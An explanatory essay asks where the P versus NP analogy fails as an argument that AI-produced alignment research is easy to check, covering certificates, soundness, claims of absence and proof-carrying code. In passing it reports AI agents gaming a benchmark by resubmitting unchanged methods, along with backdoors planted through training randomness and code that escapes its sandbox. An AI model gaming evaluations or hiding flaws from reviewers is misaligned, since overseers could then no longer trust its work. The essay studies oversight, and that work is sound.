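# Where the P versus NP analogy fails for checking research claims

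## The analogy and the terms it borrows

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. One leading proposal is to hand much of this research to AI systems themselves. If people can tell good research from bad with less effort than it would take to do the research themselves, a few human reviewers could direct a very large amount of machine labour. Otherwise, the reviewers either become the bottleneck or start approving work that they have not really checked.

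People who expect checking to be easy often cite P versus NP, an open question in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. The question is, roughly, whether every problem whose solution can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most specialists believe the answer is no, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are far easier to check than to find. In the analogy, writing a good paper is like finding a solution, and reviewing the paper is like checking it.

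OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) bases its plan on the expectation that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance. Human researchers would therefore spend more and more of their time reviewing.

Four years later, part of that plan is running. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran teams of five AI agents on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic. Each team tried to repair one known fault in a small language model, such as deception or sycophancy. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator, which scored it on benchmarks. On all seven faults for which experienced human researchers had supplied ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one. The comparison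 favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the humans $150 an hour.

That experiment relied mostly on benchmarks for checking, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to faults that benchmarks can already measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the AI Security Institute, a British government body, address the rest of the field in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that a programme of automated research must end in a judgement about whether the next AI system is safe. They think human judgement on the tasks behind such an assessment is systematically flawed, so the programme could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI system were trying to sabotage it. Whether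 a claim can be checked with little effort seems to depend on the kind of claim, and complexity theory has exact terms for the kinds that can.

### Problems, certificates and checkers

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about any input of a certain type. "Is this number composite?" is a decision problem, and for the input 91 the answer is yes, because 7 times 13 is 91. Theorists write L for the set of all inputs whose answer is yes, so "x is in L" means the answer for x is yes.

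An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some constant k, it takes at most n^k + k steps on any input of length n. This definition comes from *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook 2022), the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize. Doubling the input's length quadruples the running time of an algorithm that takes n² steps, whereas a single extra symbol doubles the running time of one that takes 2^n steps, which is not polynomial. Theorists conventionally treat polynomial-time algorithms as feasible, but Cook points out that there are exceptions. For example, no computer could finish a program that needs n^100 steps, even for an input of length 10.

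P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The evidence is a certificate, also called a witness. The algorithm that examines it is the checker, or in most textbooks the verifier. Stated exactly, L is in NP when there are a constant k and a polynomial-time checker V such that, for every input x:

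**x is in L if and only if there is a w, no longer than |x|^k, with V(x, w) = 1.**

Here |x| is the length of x, and the value 1 means the checker accepts. If x is a composite number, the certificate w can be a divisor of x other than 1 and x, and V only has to divide x by w.

The phrase "if and only if" contains two guarantees, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that every true claim has some evidence that the checker accepts, so if x is in L, V accepts some w. Soundness means that no evidence makes the checker accept a false claim, so if x is not in L, V rejects every w. Completeness alone is useless, because a checker that accepts everything has it. Soundness lets a person accept a certificate from a stranger, even if the stranger is dishonest or far cleverer than whoever runs the check.

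Working scientists rarely have a checker this good. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, benchmark scores varied a little from run to run, and some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. This is an attack on soundness that requires only repeated submissions. Monitoring detected this and other kinds of cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, which the team excluded.

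### One formula, clause by clause

The standard example of an NP problem is Satisfiability. The input is a logical formula whose variables can each be 1 (true) or 0 (false), and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Take this one, where x and y are now the formula's variables and the formula itself is the input:

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y)

The pair x = 1, y = 1 is a certificate. The checker substitutes these values into each clause. In the first, x is 1, so "x or y" holds. In the second, "not y" is false, but x is 1, so the clause holds. In the third, "not x" is false, but y is 1, so the clause holds. Every clause is true, so the checker accepts. A formula with ten times as many clauses of this size would take about ten times as long to check.

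Somebody without the certificate has to find it, and the obvious method is to try every combination:

| x | y | x or y | x or not y | not x or y | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | false | true | true | false |
| 0 | 1 | true | false | true | false |
| 1 | 0 | true | true | false | false |
| 1 | 1 | true | true | true | true |

Only one of the four rows works. If we add a fourth clause, (not x or not y), that row fails too, so no values satisfy the formula. The checker will then reject all four pairs no matter who proposes them, which is an example of soundness.

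With two variables the table has four rows, and with n variables it has 2^n. Ten variables give 1,024 rows and thirty give more than a billion. A hundred variables give about 1.3 × 10^30 rows, and a machine that tried a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. The same machine could still check one proposed row in a fraction of a second.

The toy formula slightly exaggerates the contrast. Its clauses have only two parts each, and a fast algorithm is known for such formulas, so nobody needs the table. Cook showed in 1971 that the version with three parts per clause is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Some methods for this version are faster than trying every row, but the one Cook's description cites still takes exponential time, roughly 1.5^n steps. Nobody has proved that a polynomial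 method is impossible.

### How the analogy entered AI alignment

The OpenAI paper *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies the analogy to human supervision of AI training. It likens tasks that people can do to P and tasks that people can only judge to NP. Labelling an image is a task of the first kind, which a person can demonstrate and an AI system can learn by imitation. Making a simulated robot do a backflip is a task of the second kind, because nobody can work the robot's joints by hand to produce one, but anyone can see whether the robot did it.

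They also write the comparison in symbols, with a fast algorithm H standing in for the human. If H answers a question q directly, as H(q), the setup covers P. If an AI system supplies some x and H only judges it, the condition becomes "there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1", which is the definition of NP with H in place of V.

Irving and colleagues thought that judging would not be enough, because an answer may have a flaw "too subtle for the human to detect". They proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, to reach beyond what the judge can check alone. They call their complexity arguments "analogies only" because they do not expect practical machine learning to reach everything the theory allows.

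Later the same year, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to train AI systems on human evaluations of outcomes. Their working assumption was that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They wrote that "easier" could mean less labour or something analogous to difficulty in complexity theory. They allowed an exception for yes-or-no questions, where a bare answer gives the evaluator nothing to examine, but expected the assumption to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation.

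That remark comes close to the definition of NP. Without a certificate, a "yes" is no easier to check than the question is to answer. But an explanation in ordinary language does not guarantee soundness, because a wrong answer can have a persuasive explanation, whereas an unsatisfiable formula has no satisfying values.

The fullest statement of the principle is a December 2022 blog post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022). Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gives "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of five reasons for optimism and lists domains where he thinks it holds, starting with formal problems. He writes that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, and that if they do, the principle is formally true for a large class of problems.

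Leike then turns to sports and games, where the audience has to be able to see who is winning or nobody would watch. He adds consumer products, since comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one, and most jobs, since it would be impractical for a company to spend as much effort judging work as doing it. His last example is academic research. He concedes that it is notoriously hard to evaluate, but points out that conference reviewers spend hours on papers that took months to write and still agree on much of what to accept.

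Only the formal problems on this list have a checker of the kind defined above, though in most games the rules decide who won, which is nearly as good. The argument about jobs is weaker because it shows only that employers get enough of a signal to make evaluation worth paying for, and they can get that much while missing a well-hidden failure for years. Some products are also hard to evaluate. Leike himself gives the example of nutritional supplements, which buyers cannot check against the label without laboratory equipment, so low-quality supplements flood the market.

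### Leike's reservations

Leike says that his examples do not prove the principle for alignment research, but he thinks they point strongly towards it. He argues that if reviewers could not tell good machine-learning papers from bad ones, people would count that against automating alignment research, so finding that they can should count in its favour. He adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, purely human research would be in trouble too, because whoever found a solution could not convince anyone else of it. This is a fair reply to people who would rather leave the work to humans, but it doesn't show that the principle is true.

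He also names tasks where it fails. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a file is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Much of that difficulty comes from a missing certificate, which in this case is the key. If the person who made the file shares the key, anyone can decrypt the file and look.

Two further reservations apply directly to research by AI systems. The first concerns adversarial inputs, meaning work that its author designed to mislead. Somebody can plant a backdoor in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this trick could read every line of the training code and miss the flaw.

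Leike also worries about code that may be too dangerous for a reviewer to run. Programmers normally test a program by running it, but they can't do that safely if it might break out of its test environment. In that case, he writes, rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it, which would reverse the principle. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the AI Security Institute, later called tasks "unsafe to verify" when learning from the outcome is itself dangerous.

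### Two gaps

One gap in the analogy concerns claims that something is absent. In the February 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) imagined one language model writing a large program while another looks for bugs in it. If the second model names an input and the line that goes wrong, a person can quickly confirm the bug. The input and the line work as a certificate for the claim "this program has a bug". But Leike concedes that the search might not find every bug, and a safety reviewer usually wants to know that none are left. The definition of NP guarantees short evidence only for a "yes" answer. The obvious proof that no values satisfy the four-clause formula above is the entire table, which has 2^n rows.

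The other gap concerns claims that have no exact statement. Before writing a checker V, someone has to say precisely what it should accept. A program can check that the crossing letters in a crossword agree, but it takes a person who gets the pun to judge whether an answer fits its clue. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks "crisp" if they have clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if they don't, and they count drawing conclusions about a system's alignment from indirect measurements as fuzzy.

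Leike has since accepted part of this. His later post *Alignment is not solved* describes automated alignment research as "a hard fuzzy task" and reports little progress on such tasks. He argues that researchers can make many parts of the work measurable, and that they will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does because it is their own field. He may well be right that they can understand the work, but a reader would still have to judge a claim such as "this test measures honesty", and it is unclear what V would compute.

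## What P ≠ NP does and does not say about checking

People who cite P versus NP in support of automated alignment research are relying on an argument like this:

1. Some problems are easier to check than to solve.
2. Research resembles those problems.
3. Therefore, research is easier to check than to produce.

Hardly anyone disputes that some problems are easier to check than to solve. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, where a solver has to try many candidates against the rules but anyone can check a finished grid. People disagree about whether research is like Sudoku in this respect, and P ≠ NP is not evidence either way.

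### Easy checking comes from the definition

A problem belongs to NP only if its "yes" answers have short certificates and a fast checker, so proving that a problem is in NP already involves showing that checking is easy. The P ≠ NP conjecture adds only that at least one problem in NP cannot be solved in polynomial time. It doesn't help determine whether a new problem is in NP.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth says he thinks people who spend a lot of time on P versus NP get their intuition that checking is easier than solving from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. He writes that they are entitled to conclude only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". Even this is slightly too strong, because NP includes P, whose problems are also easy to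 solve.

P ≠ NP does not imply that answers to problems outside NP are easy to check. A commenter on Wentworth's later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) gives the example of counting how many choices of values satisfy a logical formula. A simple but slow method is to try every choice and count the ones that work. But specialists generally believe that a total given on its own is hard to check.

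So the claim that research resembles NP problems needs its own evidence, and some evidence from practice is against it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to write code, argues that reliably verifying their solutions has become harder than producing them.

### A program that halts

Wentworth then gives an example of a task that he says is harder to check than to do, which is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print a single word and stop. But no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

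*Halting Problem*, a page of University of Washington course notes, sketches the proof in a few lines. Suppose a program called testHalt always correctly determines whether a given program halts on given data. A second program, refuteClaim, reads a program's code, uses testHalt to check whether that program halts when given its own code as data, and then does the opposite. When refuteClaim is run on its own code, it runs forever if testHalt returns "yes" and stops if testHalt returns "no". Either result is wrong, so testHalt cannot exist.

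One commenter objects that Wentworth has changed the meaning of "generate". In an NP problem, the solver has to answer a question that someone else sets. In the halting example, the writer can choose as easy a program as they like, while the checker has to handle every possible program. Another commenter restates the example as a comparison between producing any one x with a certain property and judging, without a witness, whether an arbitrary x has it. This commenter agrees that judging can be much harder.

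Both comments seem right, but the example is still relevant despite the change of meaning. In delegated research, the reviewer sets the question, as in NP, but the AI system chooses what to submit, and the reviewer has to check whatever it submits.

### Sending the program back

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *AI safety via debate*, replied that most people's intuitions about checking come from everyday life and have little to do with complexity theory. Reviewing papers is easier than writing them, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. He thinks such cases are relevant to delegating work to AI because they occur wherever people want to delegate.

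Christiano compares the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If someone delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, the client would need very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall" to judge it. But anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, so the client can just ask for a taller one. Similarly, a client who wants a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and stops if it finds one. This program halts only if the axioms are inconsistent. Christiano would ask the supplier to try again, as he would for any program that didn't obviously halt.

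This client gives up completeness but keeps soundness. Another commenter's simple rule does this by accepting only programs with no loops or recursive calls. Such a program never repeats a step or calls itself, so it always halts. The rule rejects a huge number of other programs that halt, but the client asked for only one. The impossibility proof rules out only checkers that are right about all programs, so it doesn't apply to this one.

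Requiring loop-free programs works because there are many acceptable programs. If a client needs a program to do something complicated, there may be no loop-free program that can do it. Likewise, a reviewer who sends back every safety argument that isn't obviously correct won't accept bad arguments, but may never receive a good one.

Wentworth replied that Christiano had drawn the wrong lesson from the example. He argued that checking gets hard when there is an adversary, even an implicit one, because the checker then has to work for all possible inputs. The claim that a piece of software is secure has this "for all" form, since it covers everything an attacker might try. Asking for another attempt helps with cases the client recognises as borderline, but an adversary would look for cases that fool both the client and the client's test, so the client wouldn't think to send them back.

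A comment on Wentworth's later essay divides the hard cases in a similar way. Work that a reviewer is unsure about poses little risk, because the reviewer can reject it or ask for an explanation. The danger is work the reviewer feels sure about despite having overlooked something. The commenter expects this to be rare with a good reviewer but admits that bugs still slip through.

I think Wentworth has the stronger argument here, but only when "obvious" means obvious to a person. The no-loops rule is sound however clever the program's author is, because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the program. Nobody has shown that people's judgments of what is obvious are sound in this way.

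### How much checking is enough

Wentworth also disputed the everyday examples. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that if including an error carried the same penalty, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He agreed that investigators have only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud, but said delegation to AI requires no more than that.

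Whether delegation requires more than catching a fair share of bad work probably depends on how often the client can try again. An employer who catches that much can correct the worker or hire someone else. But if one mistake in deciding whether to deploy a dangerous system could be irreversible, catching the next mistake would not help.

In a further reply, Christiano considered an adversarial program that obviously seems to run forever but contains a trick that makes it stop. He strongly expects that somebody could point out the trick, and that he would then no longer find the answer obvious. He asked for counterexamples, meaning flaws that remain hard to confirm even after somebody has pointed them out.

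Wentworth said that he wouldn't expect to notice such counterexamples if they existed, so not knowing of any is very weak evidence that none exist. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately obscure code, and at jury trials. Juries are notoriously unreliable, and he took this to show that jurors can't always verify a flaw that one lawyer exposes in the other's case. Another commenter found this unconvincing, because jurors may also go wrong when a court explains the criteria badly or when they decide to ignore the criteria.

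Christiano answered that one can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see how common they are, without having to look for flaws that are impossible to confirm. One can also look in fields where the truth eventually comes out. He had read some entries from a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. This is decent evidence that people can confirm a flaw that somebody has found, but it doesn't show how often somebody will find one.

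### Checking with the proof and without it

A different objection, from one commenter, is that "verify" in this context means checking a proof of an answer, and the programmer in Wentworth's halting example never supplies one. If the programmer does send a proof but it is too hard to follow, the client can send it back along with the program.

A halting program does have a certificate. The University of Strathclyde's course notes, *CS208 Logic & Algorithms*, define halting as the existence of an output: a program p halts on an input x if p produces some y when run on x. The number of steps p takes before it stops can serve as the certificate. The checker runs p on x for that many steps and looks at whether it has stopped. This check is complete, because every halting program has such a number, and sound, because a program that never halts will still be running after any number of steps.

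Checking that a program halts by running it for a given number of steps falls outside the definition of NP because no polynomial in the program's length limits the running time. A very short program can run for longer than the age of the universe before it halts, but one that prints a single word halts after a few steps, so the check takes an instant. Halting is still a case where checking is easier than solving, because a checker given the step count can eventually confirm every true claim that a program halts, while no procedure can decide the question for all programs without that count.

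Another reply puts this more generally. P and NP classify problems, the commenter points out, and one problem can have many proof systems, each with its own rules for what counts as a proof and how to check it. Suppose a problem has a sound and complete proof system S1, and an algorithm A that finds an S1 proof for an input x whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. We can then build another system, S2:

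- The proof of every claim is the empty string, so the prover sends nothing.
- To check a claim about x, the checker runs A(x) and accepts if A finds an S1 proof.

Checking in S2 is no harder than generating proofs in S1, so for a fixed problem, checking never has to be harder than solving. The checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem again. As the commenter says, this is the trivial fact that P is contained in NP. The substantial claim is that some problems have a proof system in which checking is tractable, even though generating proofs is intractable in every system.

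This reply is correct, but it gives little help to a reviewer with many AI-written papers to check. The checker in S2 saves no labour. It also has to be able to run A, and if A is an AI system that can do things the reviewer can't, the reviewer has to trust the system whose work is under review. Leike's suggestion that rewriting suspect code might be easier than inspecting it is a practical version of S2 and has the same drawback.

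### The product of two primes

One commenter proposed a cleaner example than halting, in which the supplier must produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes. The supplier picks two primes and multiplies them. The client sees only the product and has to factor it.

Suppose the supplier sends 8051. The obvious way to check it is to divide by the primes in order, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, and the first one that divides it evenly is 83, on the 23rd division. If the supplier also sends the factors, 83 and 97, the client multiplies them and gets 8051. Dividing each factor by 2, 3, 5 and 7 then shows that both are prime.

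| What the client receives | What the client has to do |
|---|---|
| 8051 alone | 23 divisions |
| 8051 with the factors 83 and 97 | One multiplication and eight small divisions |

The difference is modest here but enormous for large numbers. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), John D. Cook (not the Cook of the prize description) gives the example of the product of two primes of a thousand digits each. Finding the factors is practically impossible, but checking them is practically instant. The client can also confirm that factors this large are prime. Three computer scientists in Kanpur proved in 2002 that primality testing is in P (MIT Technology Review, *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science*, 2021).

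How easy it is to check that a number is the product of two primes depends on what comes with the number. Someone who multiplied the primes to produce it already has them and can send them as a certificate with no extra work. For a research claim, it is often unclear what the author could send. An author may know why a conclusion seems right without having anything that a fixed procedure could check.

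### Signatures and hashed pictures

Most of Leike's exceptions to his own principle depend on the same difference. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he lists a hashed picture of a dog alongside the encrypted one. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and with a good hash function it is infeasible to recover the file from the string. The missing certificate here is the original picture. If the checker had it, they could hash it and see whether the two strings match.

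He also concedes that writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. The only obvious certificate for a handwritten signature is the word of someone who watched you sign. When Leike repeated the example in his 2023 talk, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way. The signer computes one from the message and a secret key. Producing one without the key is very hard, but anyone can verify it.

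Whether an everyday task such as signing fits the principle can depend on how people design it. Unlike handwriting, digital signatures were designed to be easy to check. Leike responded to the exceptions by saying that what matters is whether the principle fails for something we are interested in. He thinks research is not an exception, but the example of digital signatures suggests that making research easier to check may partly involve changing the form in which researchers deliver their results.

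### The hardest cases, and only if the conjecture is true

Even for problems in NP, P ≠ NP implies less than the slogan "checking is easier than solving" suggests, because it concerns the hardest inputs as their size grows. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for Satisfiability gets infinitely many formulas wrong. (If one failed on only finitely many, a programmer could fix it by storing the correct answers to those in a table.) The conjecture doesn't specify which formulas these are or how often they come up.

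P ≠ NP does not apply to problems of a fixed size. There are only finitely many nine-by-nine Sudoku puzzles, so a table of all the answers would in principle solve every one. Complexity theory applies to Sudoku only if the grid can grow without limit. Research papers of up to fifty pages are also finite in number, so the conjecture would not apply to them even if "correct paper" had a perfect formal definition.

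The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?* that even if P ≠ NP, people can still ask whether NP-complete problems are efficiently solvable "on average". Typical cases could turn out to be fast to solve and only rare ones hard, in which case a reviewer would usually have no great advantage over the author. Checking has a much stronger guarantee, because the checker for an NP problem must by definition be right about every input, including one that an adversary chose.

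The other limit is that nobody has proved P ≠ NP. When a reader of Wentworth's 2024 essay asked whether he still believed it, he said yes, but gave a 10–15% probability that P = NP. Some problems known to be in NP have later been shown to be in P. According to MIT Technology Review, theorists had known since the mid-1970s that primality testing was in NP, which meant that primes had short certificates. A 2002 algorithm showed that a computer could test primality in polynomial time without the certificates.

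A proof that P = NP would not make checkers slower or less reliable, and the old certificates would still work. Reviewers would lose only their advantage over solvers, because polynomial-time algorithms could then solve every problem in NP, though not necessarily fast enough to be useful.

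## Claims that a plan has no flaw

People who delegate research usually need to know that nothing is wrong with the result. A reviewer can show that a flaw exists by finding it, but finding none doesn't show that the result is free of flaws, because the reviewer may have missed one.

Suppose that Flaw is a fast procedure that takes a plan and a suspected flaw y, and returns 1 if y really is a flaw in that plan. With ∃ for "there exists" and ∀ for "for every", the two claims look like this:

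| Claim | In symbols | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan has a flaw | ∃y Flaw(plan, y) = 1 | One flaw |
| The plan has no flaw | ∀y Flaw(plan, y) = 0 | A reason that covers every possible y |

"The plan has a flaw" is an NP claim, with the flaw, y, as its certificate. As in the definition of NP, y can be no longer than some fixed power of the plan's length. "The plan has no flaw" is a coNP claim, because a problem is in coNP if its complement, the same question with "yes" and "no" swapped, is in NP. A false coNP claim therefore has a short refutation that is easy to check, but the definition doesn't guarantee short evidence for a true one.

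The logical formula from earlier becomes an example once it has its fourth clause:

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y)

Here the formula plays the part of the plan, and a pair of values that satisfies it would be the flaw. Every pair fails exactly one clause:

| x | y | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x or y |
| 0 | 1 | x or not y |
| 1 | 0 | not x or y |
| 1 | 1 | not x or not y |

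This table proves that no pair works, but the table for a formula with many variables is far too long to serve as a certificate.

### Looking for a shorter proof

This formula has a shorter proof. The first two clauses are "x or y" and "x or not y". Whether y is true or false, one of them requires x to be true, so together they imply x. Similarly, the last two clauses imply "not x". Since x and "not x" contradict each other, no values satisfy the formula.

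In this method, called resolution, each step takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other containing its negation, and combines what is left of them. Each step is easy to check, so a short resolution proof would make a good certificate. The Oxford computer scientist James Worrell presents resolution proofs as candidate certificates in his lecture notes, then shows that they fail in general.

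His example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that if n pigeons go into n − 1 boxes, some box holds at least two. The formula has one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a box, and the variable is true if that pigeon is in that box. Some clauses require every pigeon to be in a box, and others forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. Twenty pigeons and nineteen boxes give 380 variables and 3,630 clauses. No assignment of values satisfies all the clauses, but a truth table showing this would have more than 10^114 rows.

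Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that the shortest resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. A child who can count can see that twenty pigeons won't fit into nineteen boxes, one to a box, but resolution has no rule for counting.

Haken also notes that the same formulas have proofs of polynomial length in extended resolution, a stronger system that allows new variables as abbreviations for longer expressions. So even if a claim of absence has no short proof in one system, it may have one in another.

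### What Cook and Reckhow proved

In *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, Cook and Reckhow (1979) considered all possible proof systems at once. They worked with tautologies, formulas that are true for all values of their variables. A formula has no satisfying values exactly when its negation is a tautology, so proving either claim proves the other.

The survey *Complexity of Propositional Proofs* defines a proof system, in modern wording, as any polynomial-time checker that accepts at least one proof of every tautology (completeness) and no proof of anything else (soundness). The proofs can be of any length. Cook and Reckhow asked whether some system gives every tautology a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the formula. They showed that such a system exists if and only if NP = coNP.

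If such a proof system exists, its proofs are short certificates for tautologies, so recognising tautologies is in NP. A fast procedure can translate any coNP claim into the claim that some formula is a tautology, so every true coNP claim would also have a short certificate, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then recognising tautologies is in NP, and the procedure that checks its certificates is the proof system.

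Nobody knows whether NP = coNP. Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional proof system gives every tautology a short proof, and most specialists believe that NP and coNP differ. Proving that they differ would also prove P ≠ NP, so it must be at least as hard.

If the conjecture is true, then for any sound checker and any polynomial limit on proof length, some true claims of absence have no proof within the limit. A reviewer who insists on a short proof would never approve a flawed plan but would have to reject some good ones. Like P ≠ NP, the conjecture concerns the hardest cases as they get larger, so it doesn't rule out a short proof that a particular plan has no flaw. It also applies only to written proofs. An interactive proof, in which the checker asks random questions, can establish coNP claims without a short written proof.

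### A certificate that a number has no divisors

Some claims of absence do have short certificates. One example is the claim that a number is prime, which means that no whole number other than 1 and itself divides it.

Evidence against such a claim is easy to present. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed an audience that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by silently writing out the multiplication of its two factors, which had taken him "three years of Sundays" to find. Pratt (1975) tells this story in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* and then shows that there is also short evidence when a number is prime.

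His method is easiest to see with a small prime such as 11. If we keep doubling, starting from 2, and write down the remainder after dividing by 11 each time, we get:

2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1

The powers of 2 leave every remainder from 1 to 10 when divided by 11. Each of these remainders can be multiplied by some power of 2 to give a number that leaves a remainder of 1. If 11 had a divisor d between 1 and 11, no multiple of d could leave a remainder of 1, so d couldn't be one of these remainders. But every number from 1 to 10 is, so 11 has no such divisor and is prime.

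For a large prime, the whole list would be too long to write out, but Pratt's certificate shows that it is complete without listing it. In the example of 11, the list contains the remainders when successive powers of 2 are divided by 11. The tenth entry is 1, and the list repeats from the start after a 1, so the first 1 must be at a position that divides 10, which means 1, 2, 5 or 10. The checker computes that 2^5 leaves a remainder of 10 and 2^2 leaves 4, which rules out positions 5 and 2. Position 1 is also ruled out, because position 2 would then also be 1. The first 1 is therefore at position 10, so the list is complete.

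The certificate for a prime p contains a number to multiply by (2 in this example), the prime factors of p − 1 (2 and 5 here), and certificates that those factors are prime, and so on down to 2. Pratt proved that about 4 log₂ p lines are enough. For a prime with a thousand digits, that is about 13,300 lines, whereas trying every divisor up to its square root could take about 10^500 divisions.

People still use these certificates. *Pratt's Primality Certificates* (Wimmer and Noschinski, 2013) is a machine-checked proof that the system is sound and complete, and a 2024 update verified primes from two cryptographic standards. A computer can now test primality in polynomial time without a certificate, but according to Wikipedia, this takes more work in practice than checking a Pratt certificate.

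Another example is the claim that 8051, the number from the previous section, has no divisor from 2 to 80. The factors 83 and 97, with certificates that both are prime, prove this, because the only other divisors of a product of two primes are 1 and the product itself. This kind of absence is easy to check with a certificate, though one seems hard to find for large numbers.

These examples are encouraging, but Pratt remarked on how few there were. Almost every other problem known to have short proofs of both "yes" and "no" answers also had a known fast way to find them.

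### The supervisor and the assistant

A decade before Pratt, the mathematician Jack Edmonds described this kind of certificate as an arrangement between a supervisor and an assistant. In *Minimum Partition of a Matroid Into Independent Subsets* (1965), Edmonds studied how to divide a collection into as few groups as possible when each group has to meet a certain condition. The supervisor can easily check that each group in a proposed division meets the condition, but also has to know that no division into fewer groups would work.

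Suppose five arrows drawn from one point on a flat sheet of paper must be divided into groups, and no arrow in a group may be a combination of the others. Stretching and adding any two arrows that don't lie along the same line gives every other arrow on the sheet, so a group can hold at most two. Two groups can therefore hold at most four arrows, so the supervisor knows that five arrows need at least three groups without trying every division into two.

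Edmonds proved that for all problems of this type, whenever a collection cannot be divided into k groups, some part of it is too large to fit into k groups. The assistant can hand over that part along with the best division. Finding that part may be exhausting, but the supervisor can then use it to check "with ease" that no division has fewer groups.

The supervisor has to ask for the extra evidence because a division alone doesn't include it, just as a prime number doesn't come with Pratt's certificate that it is prime.

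### Code that carries its own proof

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee, at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the same idea to software from untrusted sources. Their method, proof-carrying code, works in four steps:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as "the program must never read memory outside the area assigned to it".
2. The author of a program writes a formal proof that it obeys the policy and sends the proof with the program.
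3. The owner's computer works out from the program itself what the proof has to establish, and checks that the proof establishes it.
4. If the check succeeds, the computer runs the program.

The owner doesn't need to trust the author. If someone alters the program before it arrives, either the proof no longer fits and the computer rejects the program, or the altered program still obeys the policy.

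A program with loops may run for an enormous number of steps, but a short proof can cover them with an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true after every pass. For example, a loop might read a list of n items by starting at position 0, moving forward one position at a time, and stopping when the position reaches n. The invariant is that the position is never below 0. Each read happens only if the position is also below n, so every read is inside the list. For a list of any length, the checker only has to confirm that the position starts at 0 and that each pass adds 1.

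The author has to write the program so that such a proof exists and then supply it. A program that computes its positions in a convoluted way might be equally safe, but its author may not be able to prove it, and the owner's computer would then reject it. Similarly, even if arbitrary plans have no short proof of safety, people can ask for plans designed to have one. The previous section's rule of accepting only loop-free programs was a crude version of this. Proof-carrying code accepts many more programs but requires more work from the author.

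For example, a comment on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that most websites don't let users submit raw HTML, the code web pages are written in, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. They offer a simpler format such as Markdown instead, which makes harmful code much easier to exclude. Most users never notice that this limits what they can write.

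### Confounds and hidden steps

Researchers often claim that something is absent. "This experiment has no confound," for example, means that nothing except the factor under study explains the result. A critic can refute this by naming another explanation. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the AI agents could revise their ideas and the human researchers couldn't, and it is easy to see why this matters. It is much harder to show that there are no other such differences.

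Random assignment comes closest to a certificate. Suppose a researcher flips a coin to decide which patients receive a drug. Any pre-existing difference between the two groups, including one nobody has thought of, is then due to chance. Statisticians can calculate how often chance alone would produce a result as large as the one observed. This design lets one argument cover a whole class of confounds, much as an invariant covers every pass of a loop. The argument doesn't cover what happens after the coin flip, such as more patients dropping out of one group than the other.

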